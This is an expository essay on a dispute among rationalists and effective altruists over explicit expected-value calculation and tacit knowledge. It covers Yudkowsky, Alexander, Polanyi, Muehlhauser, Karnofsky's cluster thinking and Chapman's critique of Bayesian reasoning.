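# Tacit knowledge and explicit reasoning: a dispute among rationalists and effective altruists

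## What explicit calculation offers, and what tacit knowledge is

In this dispute, rationalists are the people who gathered around the website LessWrong and the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Effective altruists try to do as much good as they can with the money and time they have. Schubert and Caviola (2024), in *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind*, date the movement to around 2010. The two communities overlap, and before a hard choice, many of their members write down what might happen, how likely each outcome is and how good or bad it would be. They then calculate from these estimates and take the result seriously even when it feels wrong. This is explicit reasoning, in which the premises and steps are stated in words or numbers so that other people can check each one.

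Critics, many of them inside or close to these communities, reply that people should not always follow a calculation. Some appeal to tacit knowledge, which people show in what they can do or judge but cannot fully put into words. Others give much the same advice without relying on that idea.

### Expected value and Bayesian updating

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In *Feeling Moral*, Yudkowsky offers a choice between saving 400 lives for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of saving 500 and a 10% chance of saving nobody. The gamble has an expected value of 0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × 0 = 450 lives, so Yudkowsky takes it. The calculation assumes that the five-hundredth life saved counts for as much as the first, which Yudkowsky states and defends.

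Bayesian updating is the rule for changing a probability when new evidence comes in. It requires a prior, which is the probability given to a claim before counting the new evidence, and a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio give the new odds. Econlib (2007) quoted the journalist Megan McArdle, who had tested borderline positive on a screening test for lupus. Of every 1,000 people who take the test, 1 has lupus and tests positive, while 50 test positive without having it. If the test misses nobody with lupus, the prior odds are 1 to 999, and a positive result is about 20 times as probable with lupus as without it. The new odds are 1 to 50, a probability of just under 2%. McArdle's point was that doctors order the test at random anyway.

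Rationalists apply the same rule outside medicine to harder questions, for which nobody has a table of frequencies, such as whether a war will break out or a project will finish on time. They treat a degree of belief as a probability, bet on it, and later count how many of the things they called 70% likely happened. Effective altruists rely more on expected value, mostly to compare uses of money. Yudkowsky, for example, compares a $700,000 fundraiser for one bone marrow transplant with spending the same sum on mosquito nets, which would prevent about 200 children from dying of malaria, at $3,500 a child.

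### The case for writing the numbers down

Most people turn down Yudkowsky's gamble, but most accept it when the same two options are described as 100 people dying for certain or a 10% chance that 500 die. Only the wording has changed, so at least one of the two reactions is a poor guide to what to do. In such cases, Yudkowsky advises people to "shut up and multiply".

The larger body of evidence concerns scale neglect, the tendency of people's concern to barely change as the number of those affected grows. Yudkowsky's *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”* reports that people would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in Ontario than to protect one. It also describes an Israeli experiment, taken from the psychologist Paul Slovic, in which people could give towards treatment for eight sick children or for one child from the group, at the same total cost. They gave far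 more for the single child. Yudkowsky interprets this as the brain failing to multiply. If the result reflected a moral truth, each extra child in need would make the others matter less, which would be odd.

By this argument, someone who thinks it better to save 50,000 lives than 25,000 should also prefer one $100 gift that saves 50,000 lives to five $20 gifts that save 5,000 each, even if each small gift feels as good as the large one. If they choose the small gifts, they will save fewer lives and so do worse by their own standard.

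How much this matters in practice depends on how much the options differ. Schubert and Caviola report surveys in which experts estimated that the most effective charities are at least 100 times as effective as the average charity. If that estimate, which is itself expert opinion, is even roughly right, a donor who goes by feeling gives up nearly all the good the money could have done. Schubert and Caviola add that telling people about these differences changes their giving less than one might expect, which suggests that ignorance is only part of the problem.

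These experiments show that people are bad at multiplying by eight intuitively, and arithmetic is plainly the better tool for that. They give much less reason to distrust somebody's sense of how likely an outcome is, or of what a calculation has left out. Yudkowsky concedes that moral argument has only intuitions to start from, and wants the reflective ones to correct the quick ones. The LessWrong wiki's *Shut up and multiply* also qualifies the slogan, describing intuition as not the most reliable guide, particularly where a calculation is possible.

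Explicit calculation is often possible only with made-up inputs. In *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2013) argues that it is frequently still worth doing. Alexander describes a student at a rationality class who refused to estimate the probability of a computer breaking down within the month, because the number would be made up. A guess of 5% would still reflect the knowledge that computers mostly keep working, even if the true probability were 20%. The student will rely on some such guess anyway, stated or not, when deciding whether to buy a backup drive.

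To answer a stronger opponent, one who trusts trained judgement over invented numbers, Alexander cites a standard puzzle about a positive mammogram. On the puzzle's figures the chance of cancer is 7.8%, but most doctors say about 80%. A doctor who had forgotten how common breast cancer is would do better than that by guessing the rate and applying Bayes' rule, so long as the guess was off by less than a factor of ten. McArdle's test illustrates the same point. Someone who wrongly believed that 1 person in 200 has lupus, five times the true rate, would arrive at about 9%. That is well above the correct 2%, but much closer to it than the 95% that the test's 5% false-positive rate seems to imply.

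Writing numbers down also makes it harder to adjust them to suit a preferred conclusion. Alexander mentions people who approve of a war under one party's president and are appalled by the same war under the next. If they had put a figure on the suffering a war causes before they knew what the question would be, they would have found it awkward to switch. Readers can also change a stated figure and see whether the decision changes. The first commenter on Alexander's post wanted to require this check, called a sensitivity analysis, whenever someone uses invented numbers. A second replied that requiring it would discourage people from using numbers, which would be worse, and Alexander was inclined to agree.

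One commenter, James Goulding, thought the numbers themselves could do harm. He argued that listeners who hear "a fairly small chance" gather that nobody has looked into the question, while those who hear "0.05" assume the figure came from a manual. Two estimates of 50% can rest on very different amounts of evidence, and a bare figure hides this difference, which vague words convey. Alexander agreed that people should label made-up numbers as made up, and use them only where inventing them introduces less error than reasoning without them. That test is sensible, but one usually has to guess whether a case passes it. Another commenter came closest to a working rule, suggesting that people distrust any surprising conclusion that depends on a probability below 1 in 10,000.

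Alexander had already granted that explicit calculation goes badly wrong when it involves tiny chances of vast rewards. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises a reward so large that even a minute chance of its being real outweighs everything else in the calculation. People who trust their gut are good at refusing such offers. Alexander therefore wanted to use both intuition and calculation, with the made-up model as a second opinion whose errors at least differ from the usual ones. On this version of the defence, nobody has to act on the result of a calculation. A donor can lower a very high but poorly supported estimate towards what similar charities achieve. If a calculation recommends theft, it is more likely to contain a mistake than to have identified a justified theft, and one can reject it before finding the mistake.

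### Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge

Critics of explicit calculation appeal to tacit knowledge, an idea from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. His *Personal Knowledge* (1958) discusses skills and connoisseurship at length and devotes its second part to what he called the tacit component. *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can pick out a familiar face among a million others but usually cannot say how. Cycling is the other stock example. Polanyi observes in *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that people who know how to ride a bicycle cannot necessarily explain how they stay upright.

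Polanyi explains this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. We have focal awareness of what we attend to and subsidiary awareness of what we rely on to attend to it. A reader, for example, has focal awareness of a sentence's meaning and subsidiary awareness of its letters. Polanyi holds that nobody can be aware of a thing in both ways at once, and that focusing entirely on a detail we rely on destroys its meaning. A reader who focuses entirely on the letters, for instance, loses the meaning of the sentence.

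This account explains well why skilled people fall silent when someone asks for their reasons. It does not quite show that the reasons can never be put into words, because the person may be able to attend to them later, or someone else may watch and write them down. A cook who salts by feel has knowledge that nobody has recorded, and weighing the salt would turn it into a recipe. A physicist can write out the mechanics of balancing on a bicycle, but a novice who memorizes the equations still lacks the skill and will fall off. Most people cannot even begin to list the features by which they recognize a face.

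This difference matters a good deal to the dispute over calculation. If an experienced colleague dislikes a plan for reasons that haven't come up, the sensible response is to ask for them and put the answer into the model. If the colleague can't give reasons, their judgment may still support an explicit probability. For example, a nurse who can't say why a patient looks wrong can say how sure she is, and the ward can record how often she is right. A bare foreboding that a plan will somehow fail is harder to use in a calculation. It can also be given a probability, but nobody will know which part of the plan to change.

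### Talking well and deciding well

Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, brought the distinction into the rationalists' own discussions with *Explicit and tacit rationality* (2013), which he called a bad post and a patchwork. He considered which of three activities would best train a person to make decisions that work: spending a year on Yudkowsky's collected essays and the mathematics of rationality, attending a workshop and practising its exercises every week, or running a small business. He expected the reading to produce people who talk intelligently about rationality, and the business to produce people who could barely discuss it but who chose well, because business owners soon find out which of their decisions were mistakes. Nobody had run the comparison, and the workshops were less than a year old.

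Muehlhauser's main example was Oprah Winfrey, who went from extreme poverty to a billion dollars while crediting "the energy of the universe" and promoting pseudoscience. He argued that nobody gets that far without making thousands of fairly good decisions, so Winfrey must have had a tacit rationality that her explanations did not capture. He also knew managers who consistently showed sound judgement in business but made elementary errors in logic and probability on other subjects.

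The post drew on an older exchange, which began when Patri Friedman argued in *Self-Improvement or Shiny Distraction* that LessWrong gave its readers no practical ability. Anna Salamon replied in *Goals for which Less Wrong does (and doesn't) help* (2010) that the complaint was fair only for some goals. She wrote that someone who wants to sculpt, cook or sell should get clay, a kitchen or customers and notice what works. But nobody can try both buying and not buying cryonics (freezing the body at death in the hope of later revival) and compare the results. The same goes for choosing an ethics, helping distant poor people, and finding investments that will stay safe for forty years. Salamon wrote that we are forced to use reasoning for these goals, even though it is prone to failure. The usual alternative is to judge by whatever is easy to measure, such as a charity's overheads.

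Salamon was thinking of a man who hoped to improve humanity's long-term future by promoting free markets in America. He expected this to spread markets in poor countries, which would raise incomes there, then education, and eventually the number of people working on the long-term future. A commenter counted eight steps in the plan and gave each an 80% chance of success, which would give the whole plan about a 17% chance. The man could not have learned this from experience in time, but writing out the steps takes only a minute.

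Muehlhauser accepted the division and wanted to combine the two sides, using explicit reasoning to decide where to seek quick feedback and then letting that feedback train intuition. Where to find such feedback is less clear than the post suggests. One commenter who had spent some years around startups objected that it can take a lot of work to find out whether a business idea is any good, and that a simple video game gives much tighter feedback. Another commenter, responding to Salamon's post, pointed out that programmers learn immediately whether their code runs but may not learn for years whether anyone can maintain it.

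The argument from Winfrey's success fared worse. One commenter wrote that if rationality means whatever leads to winning, then every winner turns out to be rational on a close enough look, and the claim is circular. Others raised survivorship bias, arguing that finance is so large and random that luck alone will produce some spectacular successes, and that those are the ones people hear about. The essayist Gwern made this point most forcefully, arguing that a sensible teenager looks at the odds of becoming a talk-show host and trains as a doctor instead, so the billionaires come from among the people rash enough to try.

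Gwern then asked whether, without hindsight, a LessWrong member with more than 500 bitcoins, worth about $120,000, and perhaps $10,000 in other assets should keep the coins or sell them. Readers considered a simplified version with 500 coins at $100 each, $10,000 in cash, and equal chances that the price would fall tenfold, stay the same or rise tenfold. They calculated that someone who values each doubling of wealth equally should keep about 300 coins and sell the rest, which is far from both keeping them all and selling them all.

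A partial defence of Muehlhauser used a Bayesian calculation. Suppose 99% of all people are irrational but only 90% of millionaires are. Most millionaires are then irrational, but a rational person is still 11 times as likely as an irrational one to be a millionaire. The percentages were invented, as the person who offered them said, and even real ones would not show whether clear thinking makes people rich or wealth gives people time to think clearly. A single success in a field full of gamblers is weak evidence of hidden judgement. A long run of similar decisions, with the failures counted, would be much better evidence, and Muehlhauser's managers come closer to providing it than Winfrey does.

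### Three claims that critics make

People often raise several objections to calculation together, but each needs a separate answer. One objection rests on Polanyi's claim that some knowledge cannot be stated, which Muehlhauser's post extends from skills to decisions. If the claim is true, a model can omit something important that nobody can add.

The case for limiting the weight given to some arguments is separate from the case for tacit knowledge. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues for such a limit under the name of cluster thinking, and Alexander gives similar advice even though he defends using made-up statistics. They argue that models and arguments are often wrong in ways their users cannot see, which could be true even if all human knowledge were written down.

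David Chapman, a writer and former artificial intelligence researcher, claims that formal methods cannot work without informal skill. He calls the judgement about which methods to use, and how, meta-rationality. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, had argued similarly that in science no rules account for how a good idea is found, and no firm rules exist for verifying or refuting the solution. A defender of calculation can agree with much of this and still trust the output of a model chosen by feel. Accepting a cap is harder, because it sometimes means setting that output aside without having found anything wrong with it.

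## Karnofsky and Alexander on limiting the weight of an argument

Karnofsky sometimes tells people that he sees no problem with their reasoning but is "not placing much weight on it anyway". He defended this habit in a 2014 GiveWell blog post, *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, which compares two ways of reaching a decision. In sequence thinking, a person breaks the decision into questions, makes a best guess on each, and accepts whatever follows from all the guesses together. In cluster thinking, the person looks at the decision through several models, sees which choice each one supports, and weighs the results. The models can range from elaborate calculations to ideas as crude as "plans like this tend to go badly". A very uncertain model can have only a limited effect on the decision, however large the numbers in it.

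### A vaccine charity and a space charity

In Karnofsky's example, Charity A vaccinates children against rotavirus, and Charity B does basic research to improve the odds that people will one day colonize space. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives Charity A saves per dollar. They halve the figure in case it understates the costs and overstates the evidence, then halve it again for doubts about the organization's competence, leaving a quarter of the original estimate.

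For B, the sequence thinker guesses how much the research improves the odds of colonization and how many lives colonization would be worth, then divides by the cost. They cut the result in turn by 95% because it is so speculative, 75% for doubts about competence, 80% because experts seem to prefer A, and 95% because charities like A have a better track record. That leaves 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 1/8,000, of the original estimate.

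The discounts favour A by a factor of 2,000, so B still ranks higher if its raw estimate is more than 2,000 times A's. It might be millions of times larger, because a colonized galaxy could hold so many people.

A cluster thinker considers the same factors and chooses A. The calculation for A looks good and probably isn't badly wrong, so it counts heavily. The calculation for B is so uncertain that it counts only a little in B's favour. Expert opinion, track record and the quality of the organization all favour A, and the cluster thinker is fairly confident about each. None of this would change if B's raw estimate grew another millionfold.

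Robert Wiblin, commenting on the GiveWell post, thought this was a flaw. Suppose people believe the solar system is all that exists, give the space charity top marks for potential impact, and still prefer its rival. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger. Under a cap, the decision stays the same, although the case for leaving Earth has become vastly stronger. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking fails less often, but when the stakes are highest, so it could do worse on average. Karnofsky disagreed and thought an ideal reasoner might well ignore the discovery too.

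Carl Shulman, another commenter, questioned the enormous gap between the two estimates. He wrote that such gaps often appear because someone has counted the effects on future generations for one cause but not the other. Vaccinating children also affects future generations, and including those effects would bring the estimates closer together. This is a good reason to check a lopsided comparison before limiting an argument's weight. Karnofsky agreed that including long-run effects would help, but replied that the guesses about them would be uncertain enough to change the result.

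### Why a cap might lead to better decisions

One of Karnofsky's arguments is that a single bad input can ruin a chain of reasoning. The economist Robin Hanson listed ten propositions that together support signing up for cryonics, and gave each a probability of 50% to 80%. The probability that all ten hold is then between 0.1% and 11%. If one of the ten probabilities should have been 1 in 100,000, the result would be at least 50,000 times too high, and the arithmetic would not reveal the mistake. Karnofsky expects errors like this to make unusual plans look better than they are. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* gives him some support by reporting serious faults in a leading set of figures on how much good aid programmes do per dollar. But a chain of reasoning can also make a plan look worse than it is, by leaving out a second way the plan might succeed.

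Karnofsky also appeals to forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock distinguishes hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea, from foxes, who draw on many. The election forecaster Nate Silver says that foxes combine views in their own heads as a group of forecasters does by pooling its views, and he cites evidence that pooled forecasts are more accurate than individual ones. Karnofsky adds that if one component of a forecasting system differed from the rest by a factor of 10¹⁰, its builders would suspect a coding error. The success of pooled forecasts is good evidence for consulting several models, but weaker evidence for ignoring differences in scale. Forecasters all predict the same quantity, such as a vote share, and soon find out who was right, whereas nobody has a comparable record for choices between vaccines and space.

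Karnofsky also argues that a calculation can include only the outcomes its author has listed, and he expects most of a donation's impact to come from effects that aren't on the list. He thinks expert opinion and ordinary morality often indicate which way these unforeseen effects will go. If someone breaks a promise for the sake of a distant benefit, for example, the unexpected consequences tend to be bad. This is plausible, but Karnofsky offers it as an impression and gives no count of cases.

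His most persuasive example is a drunk person who has worked out that jumping from a height has a high expected value. The person could discount the conclusion because they are drunk, but they would have to choose the discount while drunk. A fixed rule against doing anything strange avoids this problem. Sober people reasoning about unfamiliar subjects face a milder version of it, as do amateur investors who are sure they have spotted a bargain that the market has missed.

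Karnofsky believes the world has a greater need for more sequence thinking than for more cluster thinking. Sequence thinking produces new ideas, lets other people find the mistakes in them, and counteracts the neglect of scale that worries Yudkowsky. Karnofsky admits that he at first resisted several arguments he now considers extremely important, including the case for giving to poor countries over rich ones, because they looked like naive chains of logic and he did not realize how thoroughly people had researched them. He therefore prefers sequence thinking for exploring a question and cluster thinking for making the final choice.

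Both thinkers in Karnofsky's example calculate and guess, so he isn't opposing intuition to calculation either. The sequence thinker has to guess the value of colonizing space, which is hardly easier to intuit than which charity to support. When a calculation is robust, meaning that its conclusion would probably survive more information and better models, it outweighs everything else and the two methods agree. Making an argument more robust should therefore make it more persuasive to Karnofsky. Better evidence for a figure helps even if he had already accepted that figure as a best guess, and so does an unrelated argument for the same conclusion.

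### The formula behind the cap

Karnofsky had defended a similar position mathematically three years earlier, in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), on the GiveWell blog. He started with two restaurants, one with three reviews averaging 5 stars and the other with 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. The website BeerAdvocate handled the same problem by treating every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66. That method would give the first restaurant about 3.97 and the second about 4.70.

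Charities don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky used the likely size of the error in an estimate. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. Suppose the values of possible actions follow a bell curve with mean 0 and spread s (its standard deviation), which serves as the prior. Someone then estimates that one action is worth x, with an error that also follows a bell curve, with spread e. After Bayesian updating, the expected value of the action is

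x · s² / (s² + e²).

With s = 1 and x = 10, the result is 5 if e = 1 and about 0.1 if e = 10. The estimate of 10 hardly matters in the second case because it is so rough.

Karnofsky applied this to Pascal's mugging by assuming that the error is as large as the claim, so e = x. With s = 1, the formula becomes x / (x² + 1), which peaks at 0.5 when x = 1 and falls as the claim grows further. A promise of 1,000 units is worth about 0.001, and a promise of a million about 0.000001. Someone who instead assumed a 99.99% chance that the mugger was lying would still value the second promise at 100 units. Karnofsky concluded that such discounts look cautious but are far too small.

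This result depends on assuming that the error grows with the claim. If e stays fixed, the formula shrinks every estimate by the same proportion, and a claim ten times as large still counts for ten times as much. The prior matters at least as much, because extreme values are almost impossible in a bell curve. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply posted on LessWrong in 2013, calculates that a value ten standard deviations from the mean is about 10²² times less probable than an average one. With a prior like that, hardly any evidence could convince anyone that they had found an exceptional charity. Yudkowsky made a related complaint in the comments on LessWrong's copy of *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*. If the prior and the estimate barely overlap, he wrote, one of them is probably wrong, and people should say that they are confused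 instead of averaging the two. Another reader answered that the charts were artificial examples, drawn to make the adjustment easy to see.

The 2013 reply includes a simpler example, in which a donor considers funding research on "metawidgets". The donor thinks there is a 49.99% chance that the research is worth 0, a 50% chance that it is worth 1, and a 0.01% chance that it is worth 100. An analysis then gives the answer 100. Such analyses are right half the time and otherwise give one of the three answers at random, so this answer is four times as probable if the true value is 100 as it is otherwise. The expected value rises only from 0.51 to 0.54, as Karnofsky would predict. But if the highest possible value were a million, with the same 0.01% chance, the expected value would rise from about 100 to about 400. The adjustment offsets large claims only if their prior probability falls quickly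 enough as they get larger.

If the probability of large values falls more slowly, the prior has a heavier tail, and there are reasons to think that the prior for charity does. Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked with the donors' organization Giving What We Can, noted in the comments at GiveWell that some health programmes save more money than they cost, so their value per dollar has no upper limit. Even a donor who is 99.99% sure that the tail is thin has to consider the 0.01% chance that it isn't, and if the claimed value of a charity is large enough, that chance alone can be enough to favour it.

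In a comment on *Bayesian adjustment does not defeat existential risk charity*, Karnofsky replied that he agreed with the title and had never meant to rule out charities that try to prevent human extinction. He objected to those that rely on the size of the stakes without offering a strong argument that they can make a difference.

The same weighting also gives strange results when used to combine models. Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, tested this with a framework Karnofsky published alongside the 2014 post. One model puts the value of a bet at 1,000, give or take 10, and another puts it at 10,000, give or take 100. Each is uncertain by 1%, but the framework produces a combined estimate of about 1,089, with almost no weight on the second. A person who thought each model equally likely to be right would estimate 5,500. Beckstead was less worried about the informal version, though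 he wanted it to let one very important consideration outweigh the others even if it was uncertain. For example, the mere possibility of a nuclear meltdown should justify a precaution if the only objections are that it would be weird, rude and against company policy.

### What Karnofsky leaves unspoken

Karnofsky can apply his cap without tacit knowledge, since anyone can write down a charity's track record or a survey of experts, but some of what he weighs is hard to state. He describes heuristics of the form "actions fitting pattern X don't turn out well", drawn from experiences that are hard to introspect on and harder to share. In the 2011 post he had written that his brain forms a prior from many kinds of cases at once, and that counting only what he could name and justify might make that prior much less accurate. He preferred to state the intuition openly and let other people challenge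 it. In practice, nobody has the figures for a proper prior, an objection that Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) takes further.

Some experimental evidence supports this worry. A commenter at GiveWell cited a study in which people rated jams, and those who gave no reasons for their ratings agreed more closely with professional tasters than those who did. But the raters had tasted the jams, whereas an intuition about a charity may rest on very little experience of charities.

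It is also hard to tell such an intuition from a rationalization. Karnofsky observes that a good cluster thinker who is asked for a reason may give a single unconvincing one because the full set is too hard to recall. Helen Toner pointed out in the comments that people who are rationalizing do much the same, and bring up a new reason whenever someone refutes the last. Karnofsky agreed that he often mistakes each for the other. As a partial remedy, Beckstead suggested rechecking the other reasons whenever one is badly weakened.

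### Alexander and the books about Venus

Alexander reached similar advice by thinking about his own gullibility. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, on his blog Slate Star Codex, he describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history and held that Venus had been a comet. Velikovsky's case seemed obviously correct. Then Alexander read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, which made him feel silly for having doubted Velikovsky. He stopped going back and forth only after reading other crackpots. Each seemed to have practically proved a theory, but the theories contradicted one another, so at least some of the proofs had to be bad. He decided that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and would believe the professors.

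Alexander calls this the correct Bayesian response. If false arguments in a field would convince him as easily as true ones, his being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1. A theory he gave a 1% chance before reading the book still has a 1% chance afterwards. If true arguments were twice as likely to convince him, the odds would rise from 1:99 to 2:99, or about 2%.

A ratio of 2 is harmless for one argument, but ten independent arguments of that strength would raise the probability of the same theory from 1% to about 91%. A book can easily contain ten arguments, but they are seldom independent, because one author chose them all to persuade. A reader who treats them as independent can be persuaded of almost anything.

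Alexander says he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that the crackpot was right, but his own calculation leaves that possibility at 1%. If the stakes were high enough, 1% would dominate an expected-value calculation. His rule keeps a bad argument from changing a belief, but it doesn't limit the effect of a small probability on a decision, as Karnofsky's cap is meant to. The rule also has little to do with tacit knowledge. Alexander distrusts arguments about the Bronze Age because he knows too little about it, explicitly or tacitly.

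Alexander still trusts his own reasoning in most cases, but makes an exception for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks most people need to resist persuasive arguments more often than he does, because salesmen and politicians could otherwise argue them into anything. He also thinks taking ideas seriously should be the last skill a person learns. He approves of doctors ignoring exciting new studies until reviews of many studies have confirmed them, because many such studies turn out to be wrong.

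Alexander also acknowledges a drawback to this defence. People without it are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but only they can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong. Everyone else benefits from these discoveries, but a community in which everyone followed his advice could not make them.

### Replies to both

A defender of calculation can point out that these are themselves explicit Bayesian arguments. Karnofsky derives his cap from a prior and an error, and Alexander derives his stubbornness from a likelihood ratio. Ord took this line in 2011, saying that Karnofsky had shown only that people should calculate expected value correctly instead of using raw estimates. Amodei replied that this missed the point, because expected value might be the right goal and still be the wrong thing to compute, much as nobody would explain the Second World War by simulating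 every particle on Earth. Karnofsky said he trusted his intuitions more than his formula and would probably keep his objection if the formula failed. It is consistent to use reasoning to set a limit on reasoning, but once critics have stated the limit in Bayesian terms, opponents can fairly ask where the prior came from, and its thin tail is hard to defend.

A more serious worry is that a cap protects whatever people already believe. A law student commenting on Alexander's essay had studied American forced-sterilization laws and found the legal and scientific arguments for them very convincing. When the Supreme Court upheld such a law in *Buck v. Bell*, the only dissenter was Pierce Butler, a conservative Catholic who gave no reasons. Someone who refused to be argued into anything monstrous would rightly have agreed with Butler, but someone who followed Alexander in deferring to prestigious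 experts could well have agreed with the majority. "Stick with the normal view" can therefore mean several different rules, and Karnofsky himself warns that it can encourage conformity with very bad beliefs.

Some effective altruists now also use "cluster thinking" more loosely, to mean supporting a modest policy win even when the larger plan also needs something much harder, because the win might matter in some other way. A sequence thinker can do this too, by including that possibility in the model. Karnofsky used the term for combining the conclusions from separate models and limiting the influence of the less reliable ones. People can disagree about that method while agreeing entirely about the policy.

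Clifton (2025), in *Whose expected value?*, suggests that intuition and calculation are both evidence about what an ideal reasoner would expect, given the same information but a far greater ability to think it through. On this view, both are attempts at the same task. Effective altruists often leave the task unstated when they say that estimating expected value is sometimes useful and that rules of thumb or gut feelings are sometimes better. A donor might find the calculation for the space charity convincing and still doubt that an ideal reasoner would agree.

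This explains why someone might consult a calculation without following it, but not how much weight to give it. Clifton also concedes that who the ideal reasoner is remains unclear, since people could idealize themselves in different ways and end up with different beliefs. He thinks that anyone who consistently asked what such a reasoner would believe might become much less sure whether their favoured projects do good on balance.

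## Chapman on the judgement that formal methods depend on

Karnofsky and Alexander consider how much weight to give a finished argument. David Chapman is more interested in what people have to do before they can write the argument down. He earned a doctorate in artificial intelligence at MIT, left the field because he thought it was a dead end, and now writes about thinking on his website, Meaningness.

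### What Chapman means by rationality

Much of the dispute comes from different uses of the word "rationality". On LessWrong it roughly means thinking well and acting to get what one wants. In *Rationality, rationalism, and alternatives*, a chapter of his online book *In the Cells of the Eggplant*, Chapman reserves it for systematic, formal methods, with rules that would fit in a book and that a person can consciously follow. Mathematical logic is extremely formal, a chemistry manual quite formal, and a to-do list barely so. He calls everyday sensible thought and action that follows no formal system "reasonableness". Choosing which methods to use takes judgement that is itself informal, which he calls "meta-rationality". He uses "rationalism" for any belief system that exaggerates what formal methods can do, usually by promising a guarantee of correctness.

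Chapman agrees that people should often use formal methods. He denies that these methods are sufficient for every purpose, that a fixed criterion defines rationality, and that any master method guarantees the best result. He attributes these limits to the vagueness of real things, which he calls nebulosity. The physicist Richard Feynman illustrated this vagueness with a chair. Atoms evaporate from it and dirt dissolves into its paint, so nobody can say exactly which atoms belong to it.

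In Chapman's sense, "rationality is not enough" means that nobody can deal with a real situation by formal rules alone. To a LessWrong reader, it can sound like "thinking well is not enough for thinking well", which is absurd. Many LessWrong members would accept Chapman's claim, so the disagreement is smaller than the tone of the exchanges suggests.

### Where the hypotheses come from

Before people can apply Bayes' rule, they need a list of hypotheses, a decision about what counts as evidence, and a way to recognize it. To choose what to do, they also need a list of possible actions. Chapman points out in *How To Think Real Good* (2013) that the rule supplies none of these, and that the rest is arithmetic once someone has chosen them.

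Suppose a researcher wants to know what causes manic depression. For every grain of sand in the universe, there is a hypothesis that this grain alone is the cause. A Bayesian who insisted on considering every hypothesis would have to rule out each grain separately. Sand obviously has nothing to do with the illness, but Chapman points out that logic doesn't guarantee this. People know it from their general understanding of the world. They have to use that understanding without noticing, because there are endless equally silly causes, such as Chapman's example of the density of the letter "t" in Austrian government documents.

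A Bayesian can group all the grains of sand under one hypothesis and give it a negligible prior. This works, but it depends on the judgement Chapman has in mind, because somebody first has to see that the grains belong together.

Chapman's work on drug discovery in the early 1990s shows how much this judgement can matter. Many drugs work by fitting into a slot in a protein, so their shape is crucial. But chemists described molecules by the bonds between their atoms, and computer models that used these descriptions predicted badly. One academic group divided space into small cubes and recorded which ones a molecule filled, but this barely helped. Chapman's colleague Ajay Jain instead measured the distance from a set of fixed points to the nearest part of the molecule's surface, and Chapman reports that this worked dramatically well. This is a single case told by a participant, but the reason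 for the improvement is clear. Jain's measurements described the molecule's shape, and correct updating cannot make up for a description that leaves the shape out.

*Probability Does Extend Logic*, a 2016 reply to one of Chapman's later essays, disputes most of his criticisms but accepts this one. It agrees that people create models rather than derive them, and that an inference is only as good as its model. Karnofsky's worry about outcomes missing from a calculation therefore also applies to missing hypotheses and options.

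### Snarks, boojums and logic

The physicist E. T. Jaynes, whose work shaped LessWrong's view of probability, wrote that the rules of probability theory are the only consistent ones for inference of any kind. In *Probability theory does not extend logic*, Chapman replies that these rules extend only the propositional calculus, the mathematics of "and", "or" and "not". This calculus has symbols for whole statements but none for the men or for Socrates, so nobody can use it to get from "all men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" to "Socrates is mortal".

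Chapman illustrates the problem with two monsters from Lewis Carroll. Some snarks are boojums, and a probabilist might write

P(boojum | snark) = 0.4

to mean that a snark has a 40% chance of being a boojum. Readers assume that both words refer to the same creature, but the notation leaves this out. Someone who read it too literally could learn that Carlotta is a snark and conclude that Edward has a 40% chance of being a boojum. Predicate calculus, which is what mathematicians usually mean by logic, removes the ambiguity with a quantifier:

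∀x: P(boojum(x) | snark(x)) = 0.4

The quantifier ∀ means "for all". For example, we can use it to write that for all x, if x is a snark, then x has a 40% chance of being a boojum. Substituting Edward for x gives a statement about Edward alone. Another quantifier, ∃, means "there exists". Combining the two lets us express relationships, such as "for every vertebrate, there exists a father".

In a harder example, Chapman starts with the rule that every vertebrate has exactly one father. DNA tests then give a 99% probability that Arthur is Edward's father and a 99% probability that Harold is. There is only a 1% chance that Arthur and Harold are the same individual. Chapman writes that probability theory cannot settle how this should change our belief in the rule. It can at least show that the rule is no more than 3% likely. The claims that Arthur is the father, that Harold is the father and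 that they are different individuals each have a 1% chance of being wrong, so there is at least a 97% chance that all three are true and the rule is false. But it takes predicate logic to show that the three claims together contradict the rule.

Kevin Van Horn proposed a similar division of labour in his response to Chapman, which he announced on Bayesium Analytics (2017). He agreed that probability theory does not extend predicate calculus, a point he had thought too obvious to mention, and said that Jaynes had failed to identify which logic he was extending. In Van Horn's view, people use predicate calculus to build models and reason about their properties. His own theorem, in *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*, therefore concerns propositional logic. It strengthens the case that probability is the right extension of that logic. One of its requirements is that irrelevant information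 should change nothing.

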